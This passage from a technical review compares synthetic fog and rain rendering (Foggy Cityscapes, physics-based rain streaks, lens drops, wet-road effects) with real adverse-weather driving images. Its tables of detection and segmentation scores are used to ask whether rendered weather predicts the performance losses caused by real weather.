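Real foggy roads offer the long distances that a fog chamber lacks, but there is rarely a visibility meter on site or an image of the same scene in clear air. Researchers therefore usually compare clear street images that have synthetic fog added with images of other streets in real fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) introduced the best-known synthetic set, Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to the clear street images of Cityscapes.

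### Building Foggy Cityscapes

The fog formula requires a distance for every pixel. In Cityscapes, this can be estimated because each scene was photographed by two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and its depth equals the focal length times the spacing of the cameras, divided by the shift. The software that matches points between the images often makes mistakes, which leave large holes and errors in the depth map.

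To repair the depth map, Sakaridis and colleagues first discard the depth of any pixel whose colour differs by more than 12 levels out of 255 between the two images. They then divide the image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and assume that each patch is flat. If at least 60% of a patch has valid depths, they fit a plane to it. They give any other patch the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. They use the planes to fill the holes and replace depths that are off by more than 50 m.

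The next step converts depth into distance along the line of sight, because light reaching the edge of the picture has crossed more fog. At 30° from the camera's axis, the path is 15% longer than the depth. The transmission map follows from t = exp(−βd), and a filter smooths it while keeping its edges aligned with those in the photograph. The method estimates the airlight from pixels that are pale in all three colours, which should be sky. It takes the lowest red, green or blue value in a small area around each pixel, keeps the 0.1% of pixels where this value is highest, and uses their median, as Xie and colleagues describe.

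Foggy Cityscapes has five fog densities, although many papers use only three. The extinction coefficients are 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre, which correspond to MORs of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. A car 50 m away keeps 78% of its contrast in the lightest fog and 5% in the densest. Even the densest is less than half as dense as the "medium" fog in the chamber test of pedestrians.

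The method suits few of the original photographs. Of the 3,475 finely labelled images, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the 550 that had an overcast sky and whose airlight pixel was sky. They added another 20,000 images without these checks.

### How rendering errors change the test

A wrong depth at the edge of an object can remove a cue that real fog provides. Fog whitens a distant background more than a nearby object, which can make the object stand out. Suppose a pedestrian with a pixel value of 50 stands 20 m away, in front of a building with a value of 100 that is 60 m away. In fog with an MOR of 150 m and an airlight of 220, the pedestrian's value rises to 106 and the building's to 184, so the difference between them grows from 50 levels to 78. If the depth map wrongly puts the building at 20 m too, the difference is only 34. This error makes the pedestrian harder to detect than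 in real fog, which leads to over-prediction of failures.

Sakaridis, Dai and colleagues found lost edges between objects in Foggy Cityscapes (*Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, 2018). They also found that the smoothing filter copies surface textures into the transmission map, so patterned surfaces receive uneven fog. Their improved version uses the hand-drawn labels to find the boundaries between objects.

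Newer pipelines often estimate depth from a single photograph. Mohamed and Huang tested the depth model in their Clear2Fog pipeline against lidar measurements, and 81% of its depths were within 25% of the true value. A method that fills the gaps between lidar points reached 97%, but it placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 m away, where fog would barely cover them. The formula uses only the product of β and distance, so a 25% error in distance has the same effect as a 25% error in fog density. At an MOR of 150 m, an object 60 m away should keep 30% of its contrast, but it would keep 22% if its distance were overestimated by 25% and 41% if it were underestimated by 25%.

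In sunlit images, the formula fades hard shadows but does not remove them, whereas real fog scatters sunlight and makes the shadows themselves softer. The leftover contrast may make objects easier to find in the synthetic images. Airlight estimated from a clear blue sky can also tint the fog blue, as Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) show in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*.

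### The same detector in clear air, rendered fog and real fog

Few studies publish all three scores for a detector trained only on clear images. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2021) do so in *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions*. They added fog to VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and for the real test used RTTS, a set of 4,322 hazy images. *ERUP-YOLO* (2024) extends their comparison to later detectors. Mohamed and Huang trained Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, on the Waymo Open Dataset of driving images and tested it on real fog from DENSE. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100. The rendered fog for Faster R-CNN has an MOR of 150 m.

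| Detector | Training images | Clear | Rendered fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Clear | 70.1 | 31.1 | 28.8 |
| YOLOv3 | Clear and rendered fog | 64.1 | 63.4 | 30.8 |
| DSNet | Clear and rendered fog | 53.3 | 67.4 | 28.9 |
| IA-YOLO | Clear and rendered fog | 73.2 | 72.0 | 37.1 |
| GDIP-YOLO | Clear and rendered fog | 73.7 | 71.9 | 42.4 |
| ERUP-YOLO | Clear, with random image filters | 77.9 | 74.1 | 49.8 |
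| Faster R-CNN | Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Rendered fog, 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 6.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Rendered fog, 50–300 m | 30.8 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

The first row looks like a triumph for synthetic fog. YOLOv3 lost 39 points in rendered fog and 41 in real fog. But the densities do not match, and in this case they cannot, because the rendered fog has no MOR. VOC photographs come without depth, so Liu and colleagues replaced distance with

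d = √(longer side) − 0.04ρ,

where ρ is the pixel's distance from the centre of the image and both lengths are in pixels. The fog is always thickest in the middle. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the centre keeps between 4% and 33% of its contrast, depending on the chosen β, and the corners keep between 25% and 61%. A person filling the middle of a portrait gets as much fog as a car on the horizon. The airlight is fixed at 0.5, darker than the averages that Mohamed and Huang measured in real fog.

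The two test sets also contain different mixes of objects. People make up 69% of the labelled objects in the VOC test images, while cars make up 62% in RTTS, which has nearly three times as many objects per image. Nobody knows how YOLOv3 would score on the RTTS streets on a clear day, so the 41-point difference does not measure the loss caused by fog.

The second row suggests that the match was a coincidence. Training on rendered fog raised YOLOv3's score by 32 points in rendered fog but by only 2 in real fog. If the same difficulty had caused both low scores, the training should have raised both. Either the rendered fog differs from real haze in ways that affect the detector, or much of the low RTTS score has causes other than haze.

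For Faster R-CNN, rendered fog seems to do the reverse and hugely under-predict the loss. The detector lost 7 points in rendered fog and 27 between clear Waymo images and real fog. Here the density of the rendered fog is known, but that of the real fog is not, and the real images come from a different camera on a different continent. A detector trained on clear images from KITTI, a German driving dataset, did just as badly in the real fog, scoring 6.0, while one trained on roughly 800 of the foggy DENSE images scored 25.5 on the held-out ones. Much of the 27-point drop may therefore be due to the change of dataset. Running the Waymo-trained detector on the thousands of clear frames in DENSE would show how much, but Mohamed and Huang don't report that score.

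Comparing the first six rows with one another is safer, because within each column those detectors were all tested on the same images. In rendered fog, IA-YOLO, GDIP-YOLO and ERUP-YOLO score within about 2 points of one another, but in real haze they are almost 13 points apart. DSNet scores higher than the retrained YOLOv3 in rendered fog but lower in real haze. The rendered scores would therefore give a developer very little help in choosing among these detectors. One likely reason is that most of them were trained on fog made with the same recipe as the test fog, so the test partly measures how well they learned that recipe. Models that have never seen fog would make a fairer comparison, but even for those, Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between synthetic and real fog.

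Clear-weather scores can also be a poor guide to performance in fog. In an early test, Sakaridis and colleagues took two networks trained on clear Cityscapes images and ran them on real foggy images. PSPNet, a leading segmentation network in 2017, scored 24.0 mIoU, while RefineNet scored 44.3.

The detectors in the table are old or build on old designs. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested a newer one, YOLOv8x, on DAWN, a small set of real traffic photographs in bad weather. With one confidence threshold for all conditions, chosen to miss at most 20% of objects, the detector missed 25.1% in fog. A separate threshold for fog brought the figure under 20%, which suggests that the detector had found some of the missed objects but given them too little confidence. The paper did not test rendered fog, so it remains unknown whether a synthetic test would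 have predicted the higher miss rate.

### Does training on rendered fog help on real roads?

Most published evidence for rendered fog is indirect. Researchers train a network on images with rendered fog and check whether it improves in real fog. For segmentation, they mostly use two small test sets. Foggy Driving has 101 images. Sakaridis and colleagues took 51 of them around Zurich with a phone and found the other 50 on the web. Foggy Zurich has 3,808 video frames from in and around the city, but only 40 are labelled (originally 16), and these were chosen for their dense fog.

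No one measured the MOR for either set. For the 2018 paper, Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network on rendered images to estimate β and used it to sort the Zurich frames by fog density. When people compared pairs of frames far apart in this order, they agreed with the network about which was foggier 89% of the time. This agreement makes the order credible, but the estimates still can't be read as visibilities in metres.

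Hahner and colleagues report the broadest set of results. They compared Foggy Cityscapes with their own Foggy Synscapes, which adds fog to computer-generated streets whose depth is known exactly. They trained RefineNet and the smaller BiSeNet on clear Cityscapes images, then on foggy ones. The table shows mIoU in real fog after training on 498 images from either foggy set.

| Network | Real test set | No foggy training | Foggy Cityscapes | Foggy Synscapes | Both |
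|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Foggy Driving | 44.3 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| RefineNet | Foggy Zurich | 34.6 | 36.9 | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| BiSeNet | Foggy Driving | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.2 |
| BiSeNet | Foggy Zurich | 16.1 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

Every entry improves on the network without foggy training. Hahner and colleagues credit the cleaner fog for the advantage of Foggy Synscapes, but the new scenes in its generated streets may also have helped. The comparison can't separate the two effects because it has no network that trained on the same streets without fog. The 2017 paper isolates the effect of depth quality better because it changes only the rendering. Another network, Dilation10, rose from 34.9 to 37.8 on Foggy Driving with the full method, but only to 36.2 with a version that filled each hole with the nearest valid depth and skipped the smoothing step.

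The gains are uneven across classes, and recognition of people improves least. Training on Foggy Synscapes raised RefineNet's score on Foggy Zurich from 66.8 to 84.9 for sky and from 35.5 to 54.5 for buildings, but lowered it from 81.7 to 75.3 for cars. On Foggy Driving, the score for people fell from 60.9 to 55.5, and to 49.8 when the network trained on all 24,500 foggy images. Similarly, in detection results from 2017, training on Foggy Cityscapes raised the average precision for cars in real fog from 30.5 to 35.3 but left that for people at 10.3. The average across classes can therefore hide that a network has become no better, or even worse, at recognising pedestrians.

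Denser rendered fog also helps less, even when the real fog is dense. On the first 16 labelled Zurich images, RefineNet scored 32.0 without foggy training, 33.9 after training on fog rendered at a meteorological optical range of 600 m, and 30.2 after training at 300 m. Adding real foggy frames labelled by the network itself raised the best score to 37.9. Hahner and colleagues found that training at 100 m or 50 m sometimes made a network perform worse than it did without foggy training.

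The newest results are the least encouraging. In the earlier table, training on rendered fog improved Faster R-CNN's score by more than 5 points in rendered fog but lowered it slightly in real fog. Mohamed and Huang then pretrained the network on rendered fog before training it on real foggy images from DENSE. With the usual settings, this scored 24.5 and 24.9, compared with 25.5 for training on real images alone. Raising the learning rate tenfold, so that the network changed more at each step, increased the scores to 25.7 and 26.1.

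The largest gain over training on real images alone was 0.0117 mAP (1.2 points). It came from Multifog KITTI, an older set of rendered fog images that viewers had found less realistic than Clear2Fog's. Even these small gains may be overstated, because Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the same images they used for testing, about 170 in total. They also report the model trained on real images alone only at the usual learning rate, and a higher rate might have improved that model too.

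Xie and colleagues trained networks to remove fog from images, used them to clean up real foggy photographs, and ran YOLOv8 on the results. With one of these networks, training on physically simulated fog instead of formula fog raised detection on Foggy Zurich from 59.7 to 69.7 mAP, but on the DENSE images both kinds of fog gave 55.3. Testing on a single real dataset can therefore be very misleading about how much better one kind of synthetic fog is than another.

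### Why a training gain is not a test result

Synthetic fog can be useful for training a network without being realistic enough to test one. In training, it only has to push the network towards features that also work in real fog, but a reliable test requires it to cause the same errors as real fog, and as many of them, in a network that wasn't trained on it. Synthetic fog that degrades performance twice as much as real fog could be excellent training material and still give a badly wrong forecast.

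The learning rate can determine whether training on synthetic fog improves or worsens performance in real fog. When Sakaridis and colleagues kept it constant, training on Foggy Cityscapes lowered Dilation10's score in real fog from 34.9 to 34.4. When they reduced it gradually, training on the same images raised the score to 37.8. The synthetic fog was equally realistic both times, so whether the score rose or fell cannot be a measure of realism. The tenfold increase in learning rate in the Clear2Fog experiments had a similar effect.

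The synthetic fog density that works best for training is also a poor guide to the density of the real fog. RefineNet did best in Zurich's thick fog after training on light synthetic fog with an MOR of 600 m. Light fog probably works better because it leaves more of the scene visible to learn from. Training images need not look like fog at all. ERUP-YOLO trained on images altered by random filters instead of the fog formula and had the highest score in real haze, though its design also differs in other ways.

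RefineNet's improvement after training on rendered fog means that the real foggy images still contained information the network had failed to use, so part of its original loss of performance came from unfamiliarity with fog rather than from objects being invisible. Rendered and real fog also probably share some features, such as contrast that falls with distance. However, a developer cannot use these findings to estimate how many pedestrians a detector will miss at an MOR of 100 m.

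### What real foggy roads add

Natural fog is patchy, but Foggy Cityscapes applies a single β to the whole image. In uniform fog with an MOR of 100 m, an object 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast. If half the road instead lies in fog banks with an MOR of 60 m and half in thin fog with an MOR of 300 m, the average β is the same, but the object keeps 8% of its contrast in the banks and 61% elsewhere. A detector that needs 10% contrast would always find the object in the uniform fog but miss it half the time on the patchy road, while one that needs 30% would always miss it in the uniform fog but find it half the time on the patchy road. Uniform fog therefore under-predicts misses when the detector can cope with the average density and over-predicts them when it cannot. Some renderers vary β with a random noise pattern, which could reduce this error if the patches had realistic sizes and densities.

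As the chamber measurements showed, the glow around an oncoming car's headlights can hide whatever is beside it, and rendered fog under-predicts those misses. But drivers also switch on their headlights in fog, and a lit headlight is visible from further away than dark bodywork. Cars in clear daytime photographs mostly have their lights off, so rendered fog may over-predict missed cars and under-predict missed pedestrians near them.

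Fog also wets the camera. For Foggy Zurich, Sakaridis and colleagues first mounted their camera outside the car, but dew blurred the images so badly that they moved it behind the windshield. Rendered fog is added to a sharp photograph taken through dry glass, so tests on it underestimate failures for any camera without a heater or a wiper. The size of this error depends more on how the camera is mounted than on how dense the fog is.

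Foggy roads are also emptier. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports an average of 0.7 people and 3.4 vehicles per labelled Foggy Zurich image, compared with 7.0 and 11.8 in Cityscapes. This should make detection easier, so rendered fog on busy streets would over-predict misses. But emptier roads can also lower precision, the share of detections that are correct. Suppose a detector finds 80% of objects and raises one false alarm per image. With ten objects per image, 89% of its detections are correct, but with two objects only 62% are. Average precision can therefore be lower on the empty road even if the detector's miss rate is no higher, and the synthetic test would then under-predict the drop in the score. Chance also has a large effect because the 40 labelled images contain just 27 people in total, so missing one more person raises the miss rate by almost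 4 percentage points.

Labelling makes real fog look easier than it is. Foggy Zurich's annotators left a pixel unlabelled if the fog made its class uncertain, and the score ignores such pixels. Rendered images keep all their clear-weather labels, so tests on them over-predict the errors measured in real fog, especially when the fog is thick.

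## Rendered rain compared with real rainy driving images

Rendering rain takes more than the fog formula because some raindrops appear in camera images as individual streaks. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, added these streaks to clear street images at a chosen rain rate and measured how much the performance of detectors and segmentation networks dropped. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, extended the tests to depth estimation and added a neural network that makes a dry street look wet. Both teams also ran models on real rainy images from nuScenes. Neither compared the losses on rendered and real rain, but their published scores make the comparison possible.

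### How the renderer works

The renderer needs a clear image, a distance for every pixel, and a rain rate R in millimetres per hour. Halder and colleagues describe 10 mm/h as moderate rain and anything above 50 mm/h as heavy. Outside the tropics, rates of 200 mm/h usually last only a few minutes.

The first step adds haze, which stands for all the drops too small or too far away to fill a pixel. At 50 mm/h these are almost 99% of the drops. The haze follows the Koschmieder model, with a transmission that depends on the rain rate:

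exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d).

Neither paper gives the unit of the distance d, but only kilometres make sense. At 50 mm/h, R^0.67 is 13.75, so the extinction coefficient is 4.29 per unit of distance. In kilometres, that gives a believable MOR of 700 m. In metres, a pedestrian 1 m away would keep only 1.4% of the original contrast, so a developer who entered distances in metres would white out the whole street. Radar engineers also express losses in rain per kilometre, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's *Rain attenuation* entry.

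| Rain rate | Extinction coefficient | MOR | Contrast left at 20 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm/h | 4.29 per km | 700 m | 92% | 81% | 65% |
| 200 mm/h | 10.9 per km | 280 m | 80% | 58% | 34% |

The haze is therefore mild. Even a cloudburst of 200 mm/h obscures distant objects only about as much as the second-lightest fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

Next, a particle simulator calculates the position of each drop of 1 mm or more when the shutter opens and when it closes. It uses drop sizes recorded in Ottawa and accounts for the camera's lens and mounting and the car's speed, so the streaks slant correctly when the car is moving. Nearly all the drops that matter are close to the camera, with 98.7% within 4 m for the KITTI camera in 50 mm/h rain.

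Falling drops wobble, which makes a streak's brightness uneven along its length. The renderer takes this pattern from a database of 20 streaks, each with 10 wobbles. It selects the streak nearest in size to the simulated drop, with a random wobble, and stretches it between the drop's start and end points.

A streak's brightness depends on the surroundings, because a drop gathers light from about 165°, compared with 70–100° for the camera. The renderer extends the photograph into a rough panorama and weights the streak by 94% of the average light in the drop's field of view plus 6% of the average over the whole panorama. A drop in front of a dark building is therefore still lit by the sky, so streaks show up mainly against dark backgrounds.

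The last step blurs the streaks that are out of focus and blends them with the hazy image. For each pixel,

I_rain = (1 − ατ/T)·I_haze + S·τ/τ₀.

Here α is the streak's opacity mask, S is its brightness, τ is the time the drop spends over the pixel and T is the exposure time. The reference time τ₀ corrects for the camera that recorded the database. A drop hides the background only while it is passing, so a longer exposure makes its streak longer but fainter.

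Exposure time strongly affects how visible a falling drop is. In *GSRAIN*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026) fitted a curve to measured fall speeds. It gives 5.7 m/s for a 2 mm drop, which therefore takes 0.35 ms to fall its own height. In the 5 ms exposure that Tremblay and colleagues assumed for nuScenes, the drop leaves a streak about 3 cm long and covers each point of the background along it for 7% of the exposure. In the 50 ms exposure that Wang and colleagues used, the streak is ten times as long and the figure falls to 0.7%. Real rain usually comes with dim light and longer exposures, which may be one reason falling rain is hard to see in many real photographs.

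After blending, the renderer restores the average brightness of the clear image to mimic a camera's automatic exposure. It leaves the road dry and the lens clean, and adds no splashes. It also draws some streaks that should be hidden behind objects or below the ground.

### What rendered rain does to the scores

Halder and colleagues ran six detectors from around 2015 to 2017 on KITTI images with rendered rain. At 200 mm/h, every detector's score showed a relative drop of at least 12% from clear weather. R-FCN, SSD and MX-RCNN fell by 25–30%, while Faster R-CNN and DSOD were the most robust. Large objects facing the camera mostly remained detectable.

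Segmentation performance fell far more. On Cityscapes images, six networks lost almost 60% in the heaviest rain. ESPNet, a small network from 2018, was among the best three in clear weather but lost 85% and came last. The streaks must cause most of this loss, even though Halder and colleagues remark that the rain hardly changes how the pictures look. Haze can't explain losses this large, because the networks lost at least 30% in rendered fog with visibility down to 30 m, which is about nine times denser than the haze at 200 mm/h.

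Tremblay and colleagues then tested depth estimation on nuScenes. At 200 mm/h of rain, the squared relative error, which weights large mistakes heavily, was about three times its clear-weather value. The sixfold increase given in their abstract apparently refers to the version with both rendered streaks and a wet-looking scene.

### The same tasks in real rain

To test on real rain, Tremblay and colleagues checked nuScenes's rain labels against historical weather records for the same place and time, and kept only the images where the two agreed. They compared 1,000 clear images with 609 rainy ones. The detector, YOLOv2 (2016), and the depth network, Monodepth2 (2019), were both trained on clear nuScenes images, so the training and test images came from the same cameras and cities.

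Their paper gives two different results for YOLOv2. In one table, mAP falls from 24.70 to 11.09. In the text and a later table on retraining, it falls from 32.53 to 16.30. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the relative losses are similar, at 55% and 50%. In the 2019 paper, Faster R-CNN fell from 19.5 to 10.1 on nuScenes, a relative loss of 48%.

PSPNet's segmentation score fell 54%, from 40.8 on clear images to 18.7 on rainy ones. The team labelled 25 images of each kind by hand because nuScenes has no segmentation labels. The depth error rose 19%, from 2.96 to 3.53.

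On a first reading, the renderer gets segmentation about right, underestimates the detection loss (12–30% in rendered rain against about 50% in real rain) and overestimates the rise in depth error (200% against 19%). Each of these conclusions needs checking.

The segmentation match is the weakest evidence. PSPNet was trained on Cityscapes and did poorly on nuScenes even without rain, scoring 40.8 on the clear images. Each condition has only 25 images, so each image is 4% of the test, and the clear and rainy images show different streets. The rendered loss comes from the heaviest rain tested, and nobody knows whether that is the right rate to compare with the real rainy images.

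The detection gap shrinks when the dataset and detector are the same. Tremblay and colleagues also ran YOLOv2 on nuScenes images with rendered rain, which allows a much fairer comparison than KITTI does.

| Model and test images | Clear | Rain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, real rain | 32.5 | 16.3 | −50% |
| YOLOv2, rendered rain at 200 mm/h | 34.6 | 20.4 | −41% |
| YOLOv2, wet-looking scene and rendered rain at 100 mm/h | 34.6 | 7.5 | −78% |
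| Monodepth2 error, real rain | 2.96 | 3.53 | +19% |
| Monodepth2 error, rendered rain at 200 mm/h | – | – | about +200% |

The rendered loss of 41% is close to the real loss of 50%, but only at 200 mm/h. The rainy nuScenes images are dark with heavy cloud, and Tremblay and colleagues note that they show no visible falling rain. They are unlikely to have been taken in rain that heavy. At 10 or 20 mm/h the rendered loss is smaller, so the under-prediction is probably larger than the table suggests.

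The rain rate at the moment of each photograph is unknown because weather stations report hourly averages. Test tracks with sprinklers offer more control, but Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* that most test-track reports give only a nominal rate or a measurement at one point.

The unknown rate of the real rain could explain the entire mismatch in depth error. Rendered rain increases depth error roughly linearly and triples it at 200 mm/h, so each mm/h adds about one percentage point to the increase. The real increase of 19% would therefore correspond to rain of about 19 mm/h, which is quite plausible. But rendered rain at that rate would lower YOLOv2's score by far less than half. No single rate up to 200 mm/h makes the renderer match both real results, so its pattern of errors is wrong whatever the true rate was.

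That argument assumes that rain caused the real losses, but it may not have caused all of the detection loss. The 609 rainy images come from only 15 scenes of 20 seconds each, so a few streets with distant or unusual objects could lower the score considerably. The detectors that Caesar and colleagues tested scored at most 10% lower on rainy scenes than on the whole validation set. That set includes the rainy scenes, but this can't explain the difference, because a 50% loss would still have appeared as a gap of about 45%. The difference may owe more to their detectors predicting three-dimensional boxes and being scored under a more lenient matching rule. Repeating the YOLOv2 test on all the rainy scenes would show whether the 50% figure holds up.

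The measured depth error may be inaccurate because the reference distances presumably come from the car's lidar, which rain also disturbs. Missing or false lidar returns could raise or lower it.

### Making the scene look wet

Tremblay and colleagues could test what the renderer leaves out because they trained CycleGAN, an image-translation network from 2017, on clear and rainy nuScenes images. CycleGAN does not need clear and rainy images of the same street. It learns to alter a clear image until a second network can no longer distinguish it from a rainy one, and the change must be reversible, which keeps the street recognisable. The resulting images have wet roads, clouds and gloom but hardly any falling rain, and the method offers no way to set the rain rate.

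In these translated images, YOLOv2 scored about as badly as in rendered rain of 100 mm/h, while the depth error rose only slightly. Real rain also reduced detection accuracy a lot and depth accuracy a little. This is good evidence that something other than streaks makes nuScenes's rainy images difficult, but it isn't independent evidence, because the translation network learned from rainy images in the same dataset.

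Some of the damage may also come from effects that real rain does not produce. The training images had blurred drops on the lens, and the network could not separate these from the scene, so it slightly blurred the whole picture, whereas real drops blur only patches. The network also adds false reflections. In one example, it put the reflection of a pole in the middle of a street that has no pole.

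The third row of the table shows the results of adding rendered streaks to the translated images. At 100 mm/h YOLOv2 lost 78%, which overestimates the real loss. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that two unfamiliar changes, wetness and streaks, do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Adding every known feature of rain to an image may therefore predict the real loss less accurately than adding only some of them.

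Human ratings of realism are not enough to choose a version. On a scale from 0 to 1, 67 viewers gave real rain photographs an average of 0.77, translated images 0.68, rendered streaks alone 0.44 and the two combined 0.52. The combination looked more realistic than streaks alone, but the detection loss it caused at 100 mm/h was further from the real loss than the loss caused by streaks alone at 200 mm/h.

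### Drops on the lens and windscreen

A drop on the windscreen hides more of the scene than a falling drop because it is closer to the camera, and it hides it for longer. A 3 mm drop on glass 5 cm from the camera spans the same angle as an object 1.2 m wide at 20 m, enough to cover two pedestrians side by side. The same drop falling 3 m away spans the same angle as an object only 2 cm wide at 20 m. The falling drop also passes in a few milliseconds, while the one on the glass stays until wind, gravity or a wiper moves it. It can hide the same pedestrian in frame after frame, so waiting for the next image does not help.

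A raindrop close to the camera bends light as well as blocking it. Different points on its surface show different parts of the scene, often including bright sky, and the image in the drop is blurred because the camera is focused on the road. A detector may miss the object behind the drop or mistake the blur for something else.

Images with drops on the lens are common. In *RaidaR* (2021), a dataset of rainy streets, more than half of the rainy images, about 35,000, have them. *Raindrops on Windshield* (2021) provides 8,190 images, 3,390 of them with drops, and a program for drawing artificial drops. The paper tests how well software finds the drops, but not how many road users a detector misses because of them.

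Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) provide the best comparison of computed and physical drops in *I Can See Clearly Now*. They mounted two cameras 29 mm apart behind a clear plastic chamber with two compartments. A nozzle sprayed drops of 1–8 mm onto the panel in front of one lens, while the other stayed dry. They drove around Oxford and recorded about 50,000 pairs of images in which the street, traffic and light were the same and only the water differed. Their test therefore controls for scene and lighting better than any comparison with natural rain.

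They also added computer-generated drops to the dry images. For a point (u, v) on a drop, their program copies the colour from (u + R·B, v + G·B), where R and G describe how the surface tilts and B is the thickness of the water. Thicker or steeper parts of the drop therefore shift the scene further. Drops that are close together merge, and drops wider than 4 mm can slide down the glass.

A U-Net, a segmentation network, then looked for road markings in the test images, of which 500 had labels.

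| Test images | Overlap with true markings (IoU) | Marking pixels missed | Reported pixels that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.594 | 8% | 37% |
| Physical drops | 0.396 | 37% | 49% |
| Computed drops | 0.287 | 40% | 64% |

The computed drops over-predicted the loss in overlap, which fell by 0.307 with them and 0.198 with physical drops, a difference of 55%. Most of the excess came from falsely detected markings. The synthetic test was much more accurate for missed markings, predicting 40% against 37% with physical drops. These totals don't show whether both kinds of drop caused misses in the same places, and Porav and colleagues did not check.

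They didn't match the amount of water on the glass either, so drawing fewer drops might remove the excess. But that would presumably also reduce the number of missed markings, which would then no longer agree with the real images. A better program might need to change how the drops look as well as how many there are.

When Porav and colleagues simulated water drops on the glass in Cityscapes images, the segmentation network DeepLab v3 fell from 69.2 to 40.5 mIoU, a 41% relative loss without haze, falling streaks or a wet road. There is no matching score for physical drops, but the Oxford result suggests that the true loss would be smaller. Even so, a rain test that leaves out drops on the glass may miss an effect as large as all the rain effects it includes.

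Much of this loss depends on the camera's housing. If the camera sits behind the windscreen, water collects on the glass between wiper strokes, while an exposed lens at the back of the car may stay wet for the whole journey. Adding the same number of drops to every image would test only one mounting, so a developer would need to measure how much water collects on the actual product.

### Wet roads and dim light

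Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, so it looks similar from most angles. A smooth film of water reflects like a mirror, especially at the shallow angles from which a car's camera sees the road. By the standard reflection equations, a camera 1.5 m above the ground sees water reflect about 18% of the light at a point 5 m ahead and 63% at 20 m, compared with 2% looking straight down. Distant parts of a wet road can therefore show more of the sky, buildings and headlights than of the asphalt. A segmentation network may label a reflected building as a building, and a detector may report a reflected car as a real one.

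*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) presents CascadeRS, a renderer that adds these effects one at a time. It mirrors the upper part of the image onto the road, blurs the reflection and blends it in, then adds puddles, haze and streaks. In tests of two segmentation networks on these images, adding reflections to the streaks caused the largest further drop in performance, and puddles caused a slight one. The effect of reflections may be too large near the car, since the renderer blends them into the road at up to 75% strength regardless of distance.

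Real rain points to the same problem. GCNet, a 2025 segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images, scored 98 for roads and 82 for sidewalks on clear Cityscapes images, but 59 and 25 on ACDC's rainy images. Its score for sky hardly changed, from 94 to 92. ACDC's Swiss streets and different camera explain some of the drop. But when Tijink and colleagues added computed rain to 30% of the Cityscapes training images, GCNet's scores on real rain rose to 79 for roads and 49 for sidewalks. These images contained no new streets, so the gain can't have come from learning to handle unfamiliar places. A training gain is weak evidence of realism, as the fog results showed, but this one was largest for the two surfaces that rain changes most.

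In dim light, a camera exposes for longer, which blurs moving objects, or amplifies its signal, which adds noise. A dark coat also becomes harder to tell from a dark doorway. Halder and colleagues' renderer starts from a photograph taken in good light and keeps the same average brightness, so it adds neither the blur nor the noise. None of these studies changes the light alone, so the share of the real performance loss caused by dim light is unknown.

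Wang and colleagues treat gloom and falling rain separately, which would allow such a test. In *GSRAIN*, they reconstruct a street in 3D, use image translation to make it look dim and wet, and then add streaks and haze based on measured drops for rain rates up to 13 mm/h. At 8.5 mm/h, there are about 1,190 drops per cubic metre, mostly under 1.5 mm wide, and the camera can resolve individual streaks only within about 3 m.

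Wang and colleagues ran two recent detectors, YOLOv10n and YOLO26n, at two junctions. Both detected a pale car near the camera with a confidence of about 0.85 at every rain rate. Their confidence for a darker, more distant car fell from 0.6–0.8 to about 0.4 as the rain increased, and at 12 mm/h YOLO26n classified it as a truck. The researchers write that this follows the trend expected in real rain, but they have no real rainy images of the same junctions to check it. The example does suggest that ordinary rain rates can affect the detection of objects that were already difficult to detect.

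### A newer detector on ACDC

Tijink and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison. They tested DINO Teacher, a 2025 detector built on a large pretrained vision network, on clear Cityscapes images, on the same dataset with Halder's rendered rain, and on real rain from ACDC. The detector had been trained on Cityscapes. The table gives average precision for all objects and for small, medium and large ones, grouped by their size in the image.

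| Images | All | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 32.2 | 5.9 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| Rendered rain, 20 mm/h | 28.0 | 4.9 | 25.7 | 53.9 |
| Rendered rain, 40 mm/h | 24.4 | 2.7 | 21.4 | 49.7 |
| Rendered rain, 60 mm/h | 20.5 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 45.4 |
| Rendered rain, 80 mm/h | 16.4 | 1.1 | 10.6 | 40.0 |
| Rendered rain, 100 mm/h | 11.7 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 29.5 |
| Real rain, ACDC | 19.1 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 41.7 |

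The newer detector was no more resistant to rendered rain than the older ones. It lost 64% at 100 mm/h, while YOLOv2 lost 41% at 200 mm/h on nuScenes. The images and scoring rules differ, so these figures are weak evidence of which detector is better, but they show that the small losses on KITTI were not typical of rendered rain.

Interpolating between the table's rows gives a rate of about 67 mm/h at which rendered rain matches the overall score in real rain. The matching rate depends strongly on object size, at about 30 mm/h for small objects, 40 for medium ones and 74 for large ones. At 60 mm/h the overall score is close only because rendered rain lowers the score too much for small objects and too little for large ones. A developer who adjusted the rain rate until the overall scores agreed would still see the wrong mix of errors across object sizes.

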